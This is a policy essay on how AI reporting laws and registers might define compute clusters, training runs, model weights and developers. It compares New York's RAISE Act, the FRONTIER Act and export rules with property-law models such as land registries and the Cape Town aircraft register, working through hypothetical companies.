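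A test based on what the sites do together, like the one in the 2026 rule, handles this better, but it is harder to verify. An inspector can see a cable but needs the operator's logs to learn what jobs ran over it. A reporting law could use both tests by presuming that sites with a very fast connection are one cluster and requiring operators to report any other sites that have taken part in the same training run. Each site would keep its own entry listing the sites it has worked with, so the record would remain usable when the links changed.

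### Measuring in megawatts

Electrical power is attractive as a unit because an outsider, the electricity company, already measures how much a large data centre draws from the grid. Two bills in the US Congress use power for other purposes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), H.R. 9183 would require an annual environmental report on any AI facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or rated capacity "in excess of 50 megawatts". H.R. 9340, which passed the House by 417 votes to 3 and then stalled in the Senate, would have state regulators consider whether data centres above 100 megawatts should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

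If we assume each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, we can compare the thresholds with each other and with two from the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. That rule let a company export up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without a licence, and set a default allocation of 790 million TPP for each country outside the most trusted and the prohibited groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

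| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Threshold | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Connected machines in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 141 MW |
| H.R. 9340 | A data centre's demand for power | 100 MW | 71,000 | 100 MW |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country allocation (rescinded) | Chips going to a whole country | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 70 MW |
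| H.R. 9183 | A facility or connected group | 50 MW | 36,000 | 50 MW |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders (rescinded) | Chips sent to one recipient in a year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 2.4 MW |
| Section 744.24 | Access provided to restricted customers | 12 million TPP | 758 | 1.1 MW |

Basalt's cluster, at 800 million TPP, would have used up a country's entire default allocation. Legislators chose the 50-megawatt threshold for environmental reasons, but it is also a fair guide to who could train a frontier model, since a facility of that size filled with H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 82 days.

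Some proposals set a much lower threshold. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would cover clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. The institute wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so its threshold has to cover chips that someone might gather in secret. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, too little for an electricity company to notice.

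Chip makers keep getting more computation out of each megawatt, so a threshold in megawatts corresponds to a different amount of computation as hardware changes, even if nobody amends it. If a B200 uses 2 kilowatts on the same basis, 50 megawatts supports 25,000 of them, or 900 million TPP in total. The same power supports about 36,000 H100s, or 565 million TPP. In Computer Weekly's *Digital Realty CTO on AI tokenomics and datacentre infrastructure* (2026), Chris Sharp, an executive at a data-centre company, argues that the industry should stop boasting about megawatts and consider how many tokens a watt produces. His company has an interest in selling efficiency, but he is right that power alone is a weak measure of output. Tokens per watt would still make a poor legal unit, because the number of tokens also depends on the model.

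Power figures also include ordinary servers, which may share a building with the AI chips, so they work best as a cross-check on reported chip counts. If Basalt reports 10,000 H100s but the electricity company has been supplying 70 megawatts, far more than those chips need, someone should inspect the site.

### When the chips change

Operators usually install a large cluster in stages. Suppose Basalt adds 10,000 H100s to an empty site on the first day of each month, starting in January. The cluster would pass 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic on 1 November. Under the 2024 proposal's quarterly schedule, which covered the next six months, Basalt would have had to notify the bureau on 15 July, when it had 70,000 chips. That is reasonable warning, and it is easier to give than notice of a training run because chips have scheduled delivery dates.

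Replacing old chips has the same effect as adding new ones. If a restricted customer in Norway has 700 H100s and Basalt exchanges 100 of them for B200s, the customer still has 700 chips:

600 × 15,832 + 100 × 36,000 ≈ 13.1 million TPP

The exchange raises its access from 11.1 million TPP to above the threshold. A register should therefore record the chip model and the number of chips, so that officials can calculate any total. Operators should update the register whenever the total rises by, say, a fifth.

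An operator can also shrink a cluster without removing anything. Basalt could change the settings on its network switches to divide 110,000 connected chips into two groups of 55,000, then join them again the following week. A law could prevent this by counting all the chips the operator could connect without laying new cable.

Section 744.24 applies to changes of customer as well as changes of hardware. If Basalt bought its chips for Norwegian customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the new use as a transfer that needs authorisation, although the chips have not moved. Operators that were already providing this much access when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

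### Who answers for a shared facility?

So far Basalt has owned everything, which keeps the example simple but is not typical. Suppose a property fund owns the Norwegian building, a leasing company owns the chips, a security firm guards the doors, and Basalt runs the network and sells access to Alder. The fund knows how much electricity the building uses. The leasing company knows the model and number of chips, but perhaps not how Basalt has connected them. Only Basalt knows which customers are using which chips, and Alder knows what it is training.

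The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this problem in its scheme for approving data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that the owner of the computing equipment should apply. An owner that could not certify everything itself had to name the other parties and might have had to obtain written assurances from them. This gave the bureau one applicant and a list of the others. In the example, however, the applicant would have been the leasing company, which knows little about what happens inside the data centre.

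The 2026 rule covers more parties. According to WilmerHale, it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. That suits a prohibition, because no party can avoid it by blaming another, but it suits a reporting duty less well. An official may count the same chips twice if the leasing company and Basalt both file, and neither will file if each assumes the other has.

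Whoever can connect the chips and decide which customers use them, in this case Basalt, should have to report. Its entry would name the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and whoever controls security. The leasing company would confirm only the number and model of its chips, but would have to file the entry itself if Basalt did not. It has good reason to check, since it will want to know where its chips are anyway.

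## Should the register list companies instead?

An entry for a cluster, a training run or a model has to name a company anyway, because officials need someone to question or fine. A legislature could start with the company and avoid much of the argument over what counts as one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would still allow rules about particular models, but would choose whom to regulate based on the characteristics of the business that builds them.

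### Why start with the developer?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, much as Caputo does, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly used too little compute to reach the threshold in SB 1047. They also raise problems that have hardly come up under existing counting rules. If a model keeps learning while it serves customers, all the computing it uses might count as training. If Heron helped Alder discover a more efficient design, Alder could build a better model with a tenth of the compute, and legislators would have to decide whether the new model inherits Heron's status. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, so that one state's law could cover a model that a neighbouring state's law does not.

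A second argument is that developers now build systems from several models and other software. One product may run dozens or hundreds of small models side by side, each doing part of a task, and none of them has to come near 10²⁶ operations. Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose Alder has a highly capable agent with no unpublished knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Separate reports on the two models could omit what they can do together.

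Other risks come from how a company behaves. Alder might guard the weights of Tern well but let a spy copy the training method, which would help a rival build something better. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. It might also use a model only inside the company, for example to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the staff and software around the model. Rules that apply to a model's properties would cover none of these risks.

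Starting with the company also makes it less important to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a developer regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models. Between these reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update. They say nothing of legal significance would then depend on where one model ends and the next begins. This goes a little too far, because officials and developers could still argue over which decisions are "major". But a mistake would have less serious consequences. If Alder wrongly treated an update as minor, the law would still cover it, whereas a developer that wrongly places its only large model below a compute threshold is no longer covered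 at all.

### Banks, medicines and a billion dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is finance. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, often with stricter rules for bigger ones, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. With medicines, the law can start with the product, because a drug takes years to develop and nothing the maker does after shipping it will usually make it more dangerous.

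The comparison with banks suits a model like Heron, which customers use through Alder's interface, because Alder can change the filters, the standing instructions or the weights at any time. The comparison suits Plover less well if Alder has published its weights. An open-weight model is closer to the medicine in that its developer cannot change the copies that other people hold.

Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute test. They aim to cover the five to ten American companies they think are at the frontier and leave start-ups alone.

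Spending is easier to audit than operations, but it too can be counted in more than one way. If Alder pays $1.5 billion for chips and uses them 60 per cent of the time to serve customers, its research spending is either $600 million or $1.5 billion, depending on whether the rule divides the cost. The sample clause also covers only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model whose reasoning roughly matches or exceeds a typical human's. A developer near the line could say its aims were more modest.

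### Two tests in sequence

The state laws set thresholds for both the model and the company. In California and Illinois, a company has duties if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and further duties if its revenue also exceeds $500 million. New York's thresholds are the same as California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. New York counts the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates (companies under the same control) for the preceding calendar year.

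Every frontier developer, however small, owes transparency and incident reports. A large one must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. National Law Review lists internal governance, weight security and deployment decisions among the framework's subjects, so the act regulates conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss laws of this kind, which apply to a company because of its model and then regulate what the company does, and call them a possible intermediate step.

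The step is only partial. The New York State Senate text requires the framework to apply to the developer's "frontier models". If Alder builds a product from a hundred small models, each below the threshold, the framework need not cover that product, even though Alder is already registered because of Tern.

### New York's register

For large frontier developers, the ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement takes effect on 1 January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the act. The statement has to give:

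- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its principal owners;
- a main contact for official inquiries and two reserves.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company only has to name owners with 50 per cent or more. If Alder sold its shares on the stock market, its list might shrink from a dozen names to none, even though strangers could then buy into the company more easily.

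The statement is valid for two years, but the company must renew it sooner if the reported facts change materially or a frontier model changes ownership. The authority is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Its public list of filers will omit their contact details.

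After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A year's fines would come to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The ban on operating without a statement is a greater threat, but a state spokeswoman gave Infobae no details of how New York would act against companies that don't register. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, which gives the state more people to act against such companies than it had at first.

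### Two federal proposals

Two proposals in Washington would add research spending to the test. One is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since it was referred to two House committees that day. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

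As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, which would also need continuing independent assessment, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The totals run to the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would come under the rules within weeks of passing the thresholds, whereas New York may have to wait until the next calendar year to cover it.

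The bill's spending threshold of a billion dollars over three years is a third of the annual rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The revenue threshold, about $17 million a year, excludes only companies that sell almost nothing, while the spending threshold excludes rich companies that have only dabbled in AI. If a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales trained one model just above 10²⁶ operations for $200 million, it would be a large frontier developer in New York but not under the bill.

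Officials could raise all these thresholds to account for inflation and cheaper computing, but they could not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models possible with less compute or money, Congress would have to amend the law.

The bill would also create a federal register at the Department of Commerce. Its filing requirements are nearly the same as New York's, but companies would renew every year and the fine would be $10,000 a day. A large developer would have to register within 90 days of first qualifying or a year after the bill became law, whichever was later. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

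The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shown privately to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill puts into legal form a framework that the company published in June. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in that meeting either of these financial thresholds is enough.

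### A new laboratory with an affiliate's chips

Suppose a holding company called Granite controls both Rowan, a new laboratory with $5 million in revenue, and Slate, which earned $700 million last year by renting chips to unrelated customers. Slate lends Rowan 50,000 chips for free. Rowan uses them for 69 days to train a model called Dunlin with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and spends $200 million of its own money on staff and data.

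Rowan is a frontier developer under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act because it trained the model, whoever owns the chips. For the state revenue test, its revenue and Slate's count together:

$5 million + $700 million = $705 million

Rowan is therefore a large frontier developer and must register in New York. The result would be the same whatever Slate sold, because the test covers all revenue.

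Payments between affiliates can make the group's combined revenue less certain. Suppose Slate earned only $400 million from outside customers last year and charged Rowan $2 per chip-hour. Training Dunlin takes about 83 million chip-hours, so the rent is $167 million. Adding up each company's gross revenue gives $572 million, which is over the threshold. Ordinary group accounts would exclude the rent, because it is paid within the group, and leave $405 million. DIGIT could prevent this dispute by specifying which figure to use.

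Under the FRONTIER Act, the group easily has enough revenue, so Rowan's status depends on spending. Suppose Slate paid $2 billion for the chips last year. The bill counts money "attributable to" AI development, whether the accounts treat it as a running cost or an investment, but the definition has no rule for dividing the cost. If the whole purchase counts, the group has spent $2.2 billion. If officials count only the 69 days Rowan used the chips, out of a three-year working life, the share is about $127 million and the total is $327 million.

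Now suppose Rowan is independent. It has raised $3 billion from investors and spends $1.2 billion this year, including rent for Basalt's chips, but still has only $5 million in revenue.

| Rule | Company test | Rowan in Granite's group | Independent Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois and New York | Revenue above $500 million | Large | Not large |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent over 36 months | Depends on how the chips count | Not large |
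| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research above $1 billion a year | Depends on whether affiliates count | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | More than $1 billion on AI development last year, or planned this year | Depends on whether Slate's chips count | Covered |

The spending test in New York's original act would have made the independent Rowan a large developer. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that Governor Hochul replaced it with a revenue test to match California. Uniform rules save companies some trouble, but this change has a serious drawback. A laboratory that spends investors' money on research before it has anything to sell can be among the most important to know about, and a revenue test won't cover it until its sales are large enough.

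The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this may exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably avoid such an odd result, but adding the usual words "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

A partial owner is harder to deal with. If Basalt took a 30 per cent stake in Rowan and paid for it in computing time, it might not control Rowan, and then none of its revenue would count. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the general worry about evasion with existing law. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and labour and banking law have tests for treating related businesses as one. They add that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would be obvious. Their answer is convincing for sham subsidiaries but not for Basalt's stake, which is an honest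 investment. Legislators could set a fixed share that counts as control, as American banking law does at 25 per cent of voting shares.

### What a list of companies can miss

Even in New York, where every frontier developer has duties, the register leaves out the independent Rowan. Rowan must tell DIGIT about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, yet DIGIT might first learn that Rowan exists from that report. The civil penalties of up to $3 million that National Law Review describes also apply only to large developers. A spending test would cover this version of Rowan, but not one that spent less. At $2 per chip-hour, a company can train a model above the compute threshold for about $167 million.

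The simplest remedy is to make every frontier developer register and reserve the expensive duties for large ones. A start-up could complete the disclosure statement in an hour, and its share of the administrative costs could depend on its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the wider objection that a law aimed at a few large companies will not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

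Joint ventures create a different problem. New York's definition of a person includes a joint venture, so if Alder and Cedar set up an equally owned company that trains a model above the threshold, that company is a frontier developer. But perhaps neither parent controls it, since each has only half the shares. It may then have no affiliates and almost no revenue, although both parents earn billions. The 25 per cent rule would solve this too, by adding both parents' revenue to the joint venture's.

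When a developer sells a model, a register of companies may list the seller but not the company that now runs the model. Suppose Alder sells Tern outright to Fir, a company with $2 billion in revenue that has never trained a model. The sale obliges Alder to renew its statement, but Fir does not have to file one, because it is not a frontier developer. If Alder then goes out of business, the register will have no live entry for anyone connected with Tern, even though Fir still runs it. A buyer that takes over the only authorised copies of a frontier model should therefore have to file as the seller's successor.

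Government projects may never appear on the register. New York's list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the act excludes a public laboratory but still covers a company that trained a model for the government. The FRONTIER Act covers entities that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, and a defence laboratory that trained a model for its own use might not qualify. The bill lets a company that deploys a model confidentially for national security reasons postpone its public report if it sends the report to Commerce at or before deployment. A government could similarly keep a confidential entry for its own projects, open to a few cleared officials and legislators. None of these registers can reach another country's state project unless it works through a company that does business in the United States.

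Finally, a customer who finds Alder on New York's published list cannot tell from it which of Alder's models the act covers. The transparency reports on Alder's website may help, but the customer has to know where to look, and Alder needs no such report for a model it uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's treatment of model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave, suggests a solution. They would let each developer divide its products as it likes, as long as an up-to-date specification covers every model it offers to the public.

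A register could also attach a record of each released version to the company's entry. New York may not need a new law to do this, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could rely on that wording to ask for the name, release date and hash of every frontier model a company deploys. Alder might reply that the act lists what the statement must identify, and that models are not on the list. If DIGIT's reading prevailed, DIGIT could publish the names and release dates beside the company's name, and a customer could look up Tern without first knowing who made it.

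## How do these units differ from land and chattels?

Alder's contract with Basalt binds only those two companies. A duty on a buyer or cloud provider that has never dealt with Alder has to work more like property law, which can bind people who haven't agreed to be bound. Lawyers call this kind of right *in rem*, meaning a right in a thing that binds people generally. A contract right is *in personam*, meaning it binds particular people.

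People who never agreed to a duty must be able to find out easily what it is. Newman and Smith (2024), in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement*, give the example of a car in an airport car park whose owner is in Australia. A passer-by who knows nothing about her plans still knows to leave the car alone. Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, adds that the passer-by doesn't need to know who owns the car, whether it is leased, or whether a lender has a claim on it. The passer-by respects all these rights by leaving the car alone.

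### A short list of rights

Property law also keeps strangers' duties simple by limiting the kinds of rights an owner can create. People can put almost anything lawful in a contract, but property rights come from a short standard list. For land in common-law countries, the list includes outright ownership, ownership for life, leases, and certain rights over a neighbour's land, such as a right of way. European lawyers call this principle *numerus clausus*, "the number is closed". English and American courts follow it too, mostly without naming it.

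In the leading English case, Keppell v Bailey (1834), the buyers of an ironworks had promised, for themselves and all later owners, to get their limestone from one quarry and carry it on one railway. The court held that the promise bound the people who made it but not a later owner. Lord Brougham reasoned that if owners could attach any terms they liked to land, a buyer could hardly know what rights and obligations came with a plot.

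Merrill and Smith (2000), in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, turn this reasoning into an economic argument. Suppose a hundred people own watches, and one of them sells a friend the right to use his on Mondays. The sale is worth $10 to the seller. But if the right binds later owners, anyone who buys a watch from any of the hundred must check whether its Monday use has been sold, and this costs each owner $1. The seller still gains $9, but the group loses $90 overall.

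The seller's own watch will sell for less without its Mondays, but he has no such reason to care about the other ninety-nine watches. Their owners could in theory pay him not to create the right, though finding one another and agreeing on a price would cost far more than it was worth. Merrill and Smith therefore think the law is right to leave the Monday arrangement as a contract between the two friends.

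The same problem could arise with models. Suppose Alder licenses Tern to Cedar and promises Cedar a veto over any fine-tuning by anyone who later holds the weights. If courts enforced the veto against people who never agreed to it, every company that bought weights from any developer would have to check for similar clauses. A reporting law would cause similar trouble if its duties varied from model to model. A cloud company that hosts fifty models can learn one standard set of duties but would struggle with fifty different sets that developers had each negotiated with officials.

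A closed list sometimes stops people from doing something sensible. Merrill and Smith accept this, and they favour several standard forms that people can combine. For example, a ten-year lease that ends early if the war ends first uses only standard parts. It has almost the same effect as a lease "for the duration of the war", a phrase whose meaning American courts have disagreed about.

Another answer is to let owners create unusual rights and list them in a register. *Property Without Law* (Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues) notes that land registers made it easier to give notice of rights, which let the law recognise more kinds of them. It also describes software that makes a contract term follow a digital asset from buyer to buyer. An EU directive entitles artists to a share of the price when someone resells their work. American artists have no such statutory right, but OpenSea,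 a marketplace for digital tokens, has offered contracts written in code that automatically pay the artist at each resale.

These methods help buyers, who have a reason to read the record before they pay. They are less useful for people who only need to avoid infringing a right and won't search a register each time they act. The software also couldn't enforce anything against a buyer who copied a file of weights and ran it elsewhere.

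### Things and bundles

Many American lawyers would object to defining property in terms of things. They see it as a bundle of separate rights that people hold against one another. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, lend it, sell it and keep others off it, and in this view legislators can add or remove any of these rights without changing the others. *Property and Information* (2025) says this view has dominated American scholarship.

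Smith replies that no legal system could feasibly define ownership by listing what each person may do with every feature of every object. Instead, the law draws a boundary around features that are most useful together, such as a field's soil, moisture and capacity to support a building, and requires outsiders to keep out. It adds narrower rules for problems that cross the boundary, such as smells. Smith calls these packages modules. Just as a mechanic can change a car's brakes without thinking about the fuel injection, a neighbour can ignore most of what happens inside a field. Cash is the extreme case, since an honest recipient can own a banknote even if it came from a thief.

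In *A Bundle Theorist Holds On to His Collection of Sticks*, Munzer (2011) thinks Merrill and Smith overemphasize the right to exclude. The rights to use and to transfer are also important, and someone with a right to use a public park cannot exclude anyone from it. He adds that a cluster of rights and powers describes intangible property better than a right to exclude does. In *Property as Modularity*, Merrill agrees with Smith that things are central to property law, but has some reservations about modules.

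A register of AI needs to list rights and also to define things with clear boundaries. Alder may train, run and sell Tern, the cloud company may run it but not alter it, and Basalt may only store it. Only a list of rights properly describes how this bundle is divided among the three companies. But the list doesn't help an engineer who finds a large file on a server and wonders whether she may open it. She needs a simple rule about a thing with a clear boundary.

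### How land becomes identifiable

Land stays where it is and nobody can copy it, so it is the easiest thing to register. Even so, identifying a plot takes several steps. Suppose Basalt wants to buy a field in England for a new data centre.

1. A surveyor measures the field from fixed features, such as a road or a boundary stone, and draws a plan.
2. The land registry gives the plot a title number, which stays the same when the owner changes.
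3. Under that number, the registry records a description of the plot, the owner's name with any limits on the power to sell, and burdens such as mortgages.
4. Before Basalt pays, its solicitor searches the register under the title number. If a bank has a mortgage, Basalt can insist that the seller pay it off.

Some rights bind Basalt without appearing in the register. These normally include leases of up to seven years, and can include the rights of someone who occupies the land, if a reasonably careful inspection would reveal that person's presence. A prudent buyer therefore checks the register and inspects the field. The plan normally shows only the general position of the boundary, so neighbours can still dispute its exact position.

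American counties mostly keep copies of deeds and mortgages without guaranteeing that the seller owns the land, so buyers often take out title insurance. The English registry guarantees title and pays compensation for some of its mistakes. Under both systems, two people who cite the same plot mean the same piece of ground, whereas two people who mention "Heron" may mean different weights. When an owner sells half a field, the English registry opens a new title for that half, and a register of models could similarly open a new entry for a version that Birch had modified.

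### How possession identifies chattels

Most chattels, or movable things, are not registered, because possession serves the same purpose. Newman and Smith start from the facts that someone has to hold a hammer to use it and that very few people can hold it at once. Holding the hammer gives physical control, but possession lasts longer than that. A traveller in Australia still possesses the car she left behind as long as she can go back to it and nobody else has taken it.

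Possession can create duties for strangers only if they can tell that someone possesses a thing and can easily follow the resulting duty. People must also take effective control of a thing before they can claim possession, which discourages them from claiming too much. An object's edges settle most disputes about what a claim includes, but some cases are borderline. *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World* (Smith, 2023) observes that a leg is clearly part of a chair but a slipcover less clearly so.

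Possession is weaker evidence for a buyer or a lender. The seller may have borrowed or stolen the thing, and under English and American law someone who buys from a thief usually has to give it back, even if she bought it honestly. The risk is too small to justify a register of hammers, but states do keep registers for a few valuable kinds of chattel, including ships and aircraft.

American lenders use a register arranged by the borrower's name for ordinary business equipment. Hadfield notes that such registers let businesses borrow against machinery, stock and unpaid invoices. A bank that lends to Basalt against its 50,000 chips can file a short notice under Basalt's name, claiming its computing equipment without listing serial numbers. Another lender who searches for Basalt will find the notice. If Basalt then sells 5,000 of the chips to Cedar without the bank's permission, the bank will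 probably still have a claim on them, but a search under Cedar's name may not reveal it. A register of AI companies has the same weakness when a developer sells a model, as Alder did when it sold one to Fir.

### Aircraft and the Cape Town Convention

An airliner can visit three countries in a day, and each may have its own rules about who can seize it for a debt. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol give lenders, lessors and buyers a single international register, which works online and has its base in Dublin. It covers objects above these sizes:

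- airframes of a type certified to carry at least eight people, including crew, or more than 2,750 kilograms of goods;
- helicopters of a type certified to carry at least five people, including crew, or more than 450 kilograms of goods;
- jet engines with at least 1,750 pounds of thrust, and other aircraft engines with at least 550 horsepower.

The protocol excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service. Otherwise, whether it covers an airframe or helicopter depends on the official certificate for the design. A buyer can therefore know whether the protocol applies before the aircraft is built, and the answer doesn't change when the aircraft flies half empty. A model's status under a compute threshold is less stable, because later training can push its total compute above the threshold.

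Suppose an airline borrows $60 million to buy a jet with two engines.

1. The airline and the lender sign an agreement that identifies the airframe and each engine by manufacturer, model and serial number. Under the protocol, these three facts are enough.
2. The lender makes three entries in the register, one for each object, and the airline consents to them online.
3. A second lender, thinking of making its own loan, searches for the airframe's serial number and finds the first lender's claim.
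4. If the airline fails to repay both loans, the lender that registered first normally gets its money first.

If the first lender forgets to register and the second one registers, the second has priority even if it knew about the earlier loan. This rule means courts don't have to decide who knew what, and although it may seem unfair, the first lender could have protected itself by registering in an afternoon.

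Engines have their own entries because airlines often swap them. If an airline moves an engine to another aircraft, the lender's claim goes with it, and the other aircraft's owner does not become the engine's owner. Chips in a cluster are similar. They have serial numbers, and a lender or an official could track them in much the same way, although an airliner usually has two engines and Basalt's cluster has 50,000 chips.

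This method would not work for weights. A manufacturer gives each engine its own serial number, even when the engines are identical. Every exact copy of Tern has the same hash, so a lender cannot use the hash to identify which copy its claim covers or how many others there are.

### Comparing the units

| Unit | Boundary | Location | How long it lasts | Copying | Exclusive control | What a stranger can see |
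|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Surveyed line | Fixed | Indefinitely | Impossible | Usually one occupier | Fences, buildings, title record |
| Aircraft | The machine's own edges | One place at a time | Decades | A second machine has its own number | One operator at a time | Markings and serial plate |
| Compute cluster | Depends on the legal test | One or more sites | Until the operator rearranges it | Needs more chips | The operator, within its contracts | Buildings and power lines, but not who uses the chips |
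| Training run | Depends on which work counts | Wherever the chips are | Weeks or months | Someone can repeat it | Shared by developer and chip operator | Almost nothing |
| Stored copy of weights | One file or set of files | A storage device | Until deletion | Minutes, with no loss to the holder | Over that copy only | Nothing without access |
| Released model version | One set of weights | Nowhere in particular | As long as any copy | Exact copies are the same version | Lost once others hold copies | A product name |
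| Company | Its legal identity | A registered address | Until dissolution | A new company is a new person | Its owners and directors | Its name in a public register |

A stored copy of weights is the unit that looks most like a chattel, since it occupies a particular disk and the disk's owner can lock it away. But controlling the copy gives no control over the information that makes it valuable. Newman and Smith call this information a file and each physical copy an instance. Someone who holds a car knows that nobody else is driving it, but someone who holds an instance of Tern can't tell from that whether other instances exist or who has them. Newman and Smith conclude that such a holder can't be the gatekeeper for the file in the way that a garage is for a car left in its care.

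A run is an event, so its entry in a register would be more like a birth certificate than a land title. States have recorded births and marriages for centuries, though nobody owns them. An entry for a run can establish when it happened, who directed it and how much compute it used. It cannot serve as a warning to outsiders not to interfere, because most of them hear of the run only after it has ended.

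A cluster consists of chattels, often standing on somebody else's land. Suppose Basalt's lease on its main site ends. Basalt can normally take away its own chips, which slide out of their racks. Cooling pipes that builders have set into the walls may have become fixtures, which belong to the landowner. If a leasing company owns a third of the chips, it can take those back under its own contract. A single cluster may therefore have three owners and be split among them. For this reason, the chips should also be recorded separately from the cluster, as an airliner's engines are recorded separately from the airliner.

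### Theft, sale, return and destruction

If a thief carries off a rack of chips, Basalt no longer has them, and the law of theft applies as it would to a bicycle. An intruder who secretly runs jobs on the chips overnight takes computing time, but Basalt can use the chips again in the morning. An intruder could ruin a training run or copy what it has produced so far, but couldn't carry it off.

Copying weights is harder to classify. The main civil claim for taking someone's goods is conversion, and the usual remedy makes the taker pay their full value, as if he had bought them. This makes sense when the owner has lost the goods. Newman and Smith find that American courts disagree about data. New York's highest court allowed a claim for electronic records in 2007, after a company cut off a former agent's access to its computers. In 2018 a federal court in New York held that copying files is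 not conversion if the owner can still use them. An Arizona court took the same view of a copied customer list. But a New York trial court found conversion where someone had copied the only version of a file and deleted the original.

On this approach, the intruder who copied Tern from Basalt's storage did not convert it, because Alder still has the weights. He would have converted it if he had also deleted every copy Alder could reach. Newman and Smith would draw roughly the same line, and would hold liable only people who knew what they were doing. They worry that a wider rule would in effect create new intellectual property without copyright's limits. This is a reasonable way to settle private disputes, since deleting Alder's copies would cost Alder a great deal of money. But the danger to the public comes from the intruder's copy, so a reporting law should refer to unauthorised copying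 and avoid borrowing the word "theft" from property law.

The sale of an aircraft moves one object from one owner to another. When Alder sells Tern, Fir receives a copy, and Alder keeps its own copies until it deletes them. The difference is clearest when a seller cheats by selling the same thing twice. Only one buyer can have an aircraft, so the law must decide which, and Bechtold and colleagues describe property law as the tie-breaker between such incompatible contracts. Two buyers of Tern can both run it. Their contracts conflict only if Alder promised each buyer that it would be the sole holder, and by then the second copy may already be abroad.

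To buy a cluster, a company would have to acquire the chips, network equipment, lease and electricity contract, perhaps from four different sellers. A developer can sell its booking for the chips or the weights a training run produces, but it can't sell the run itself once it has happened.

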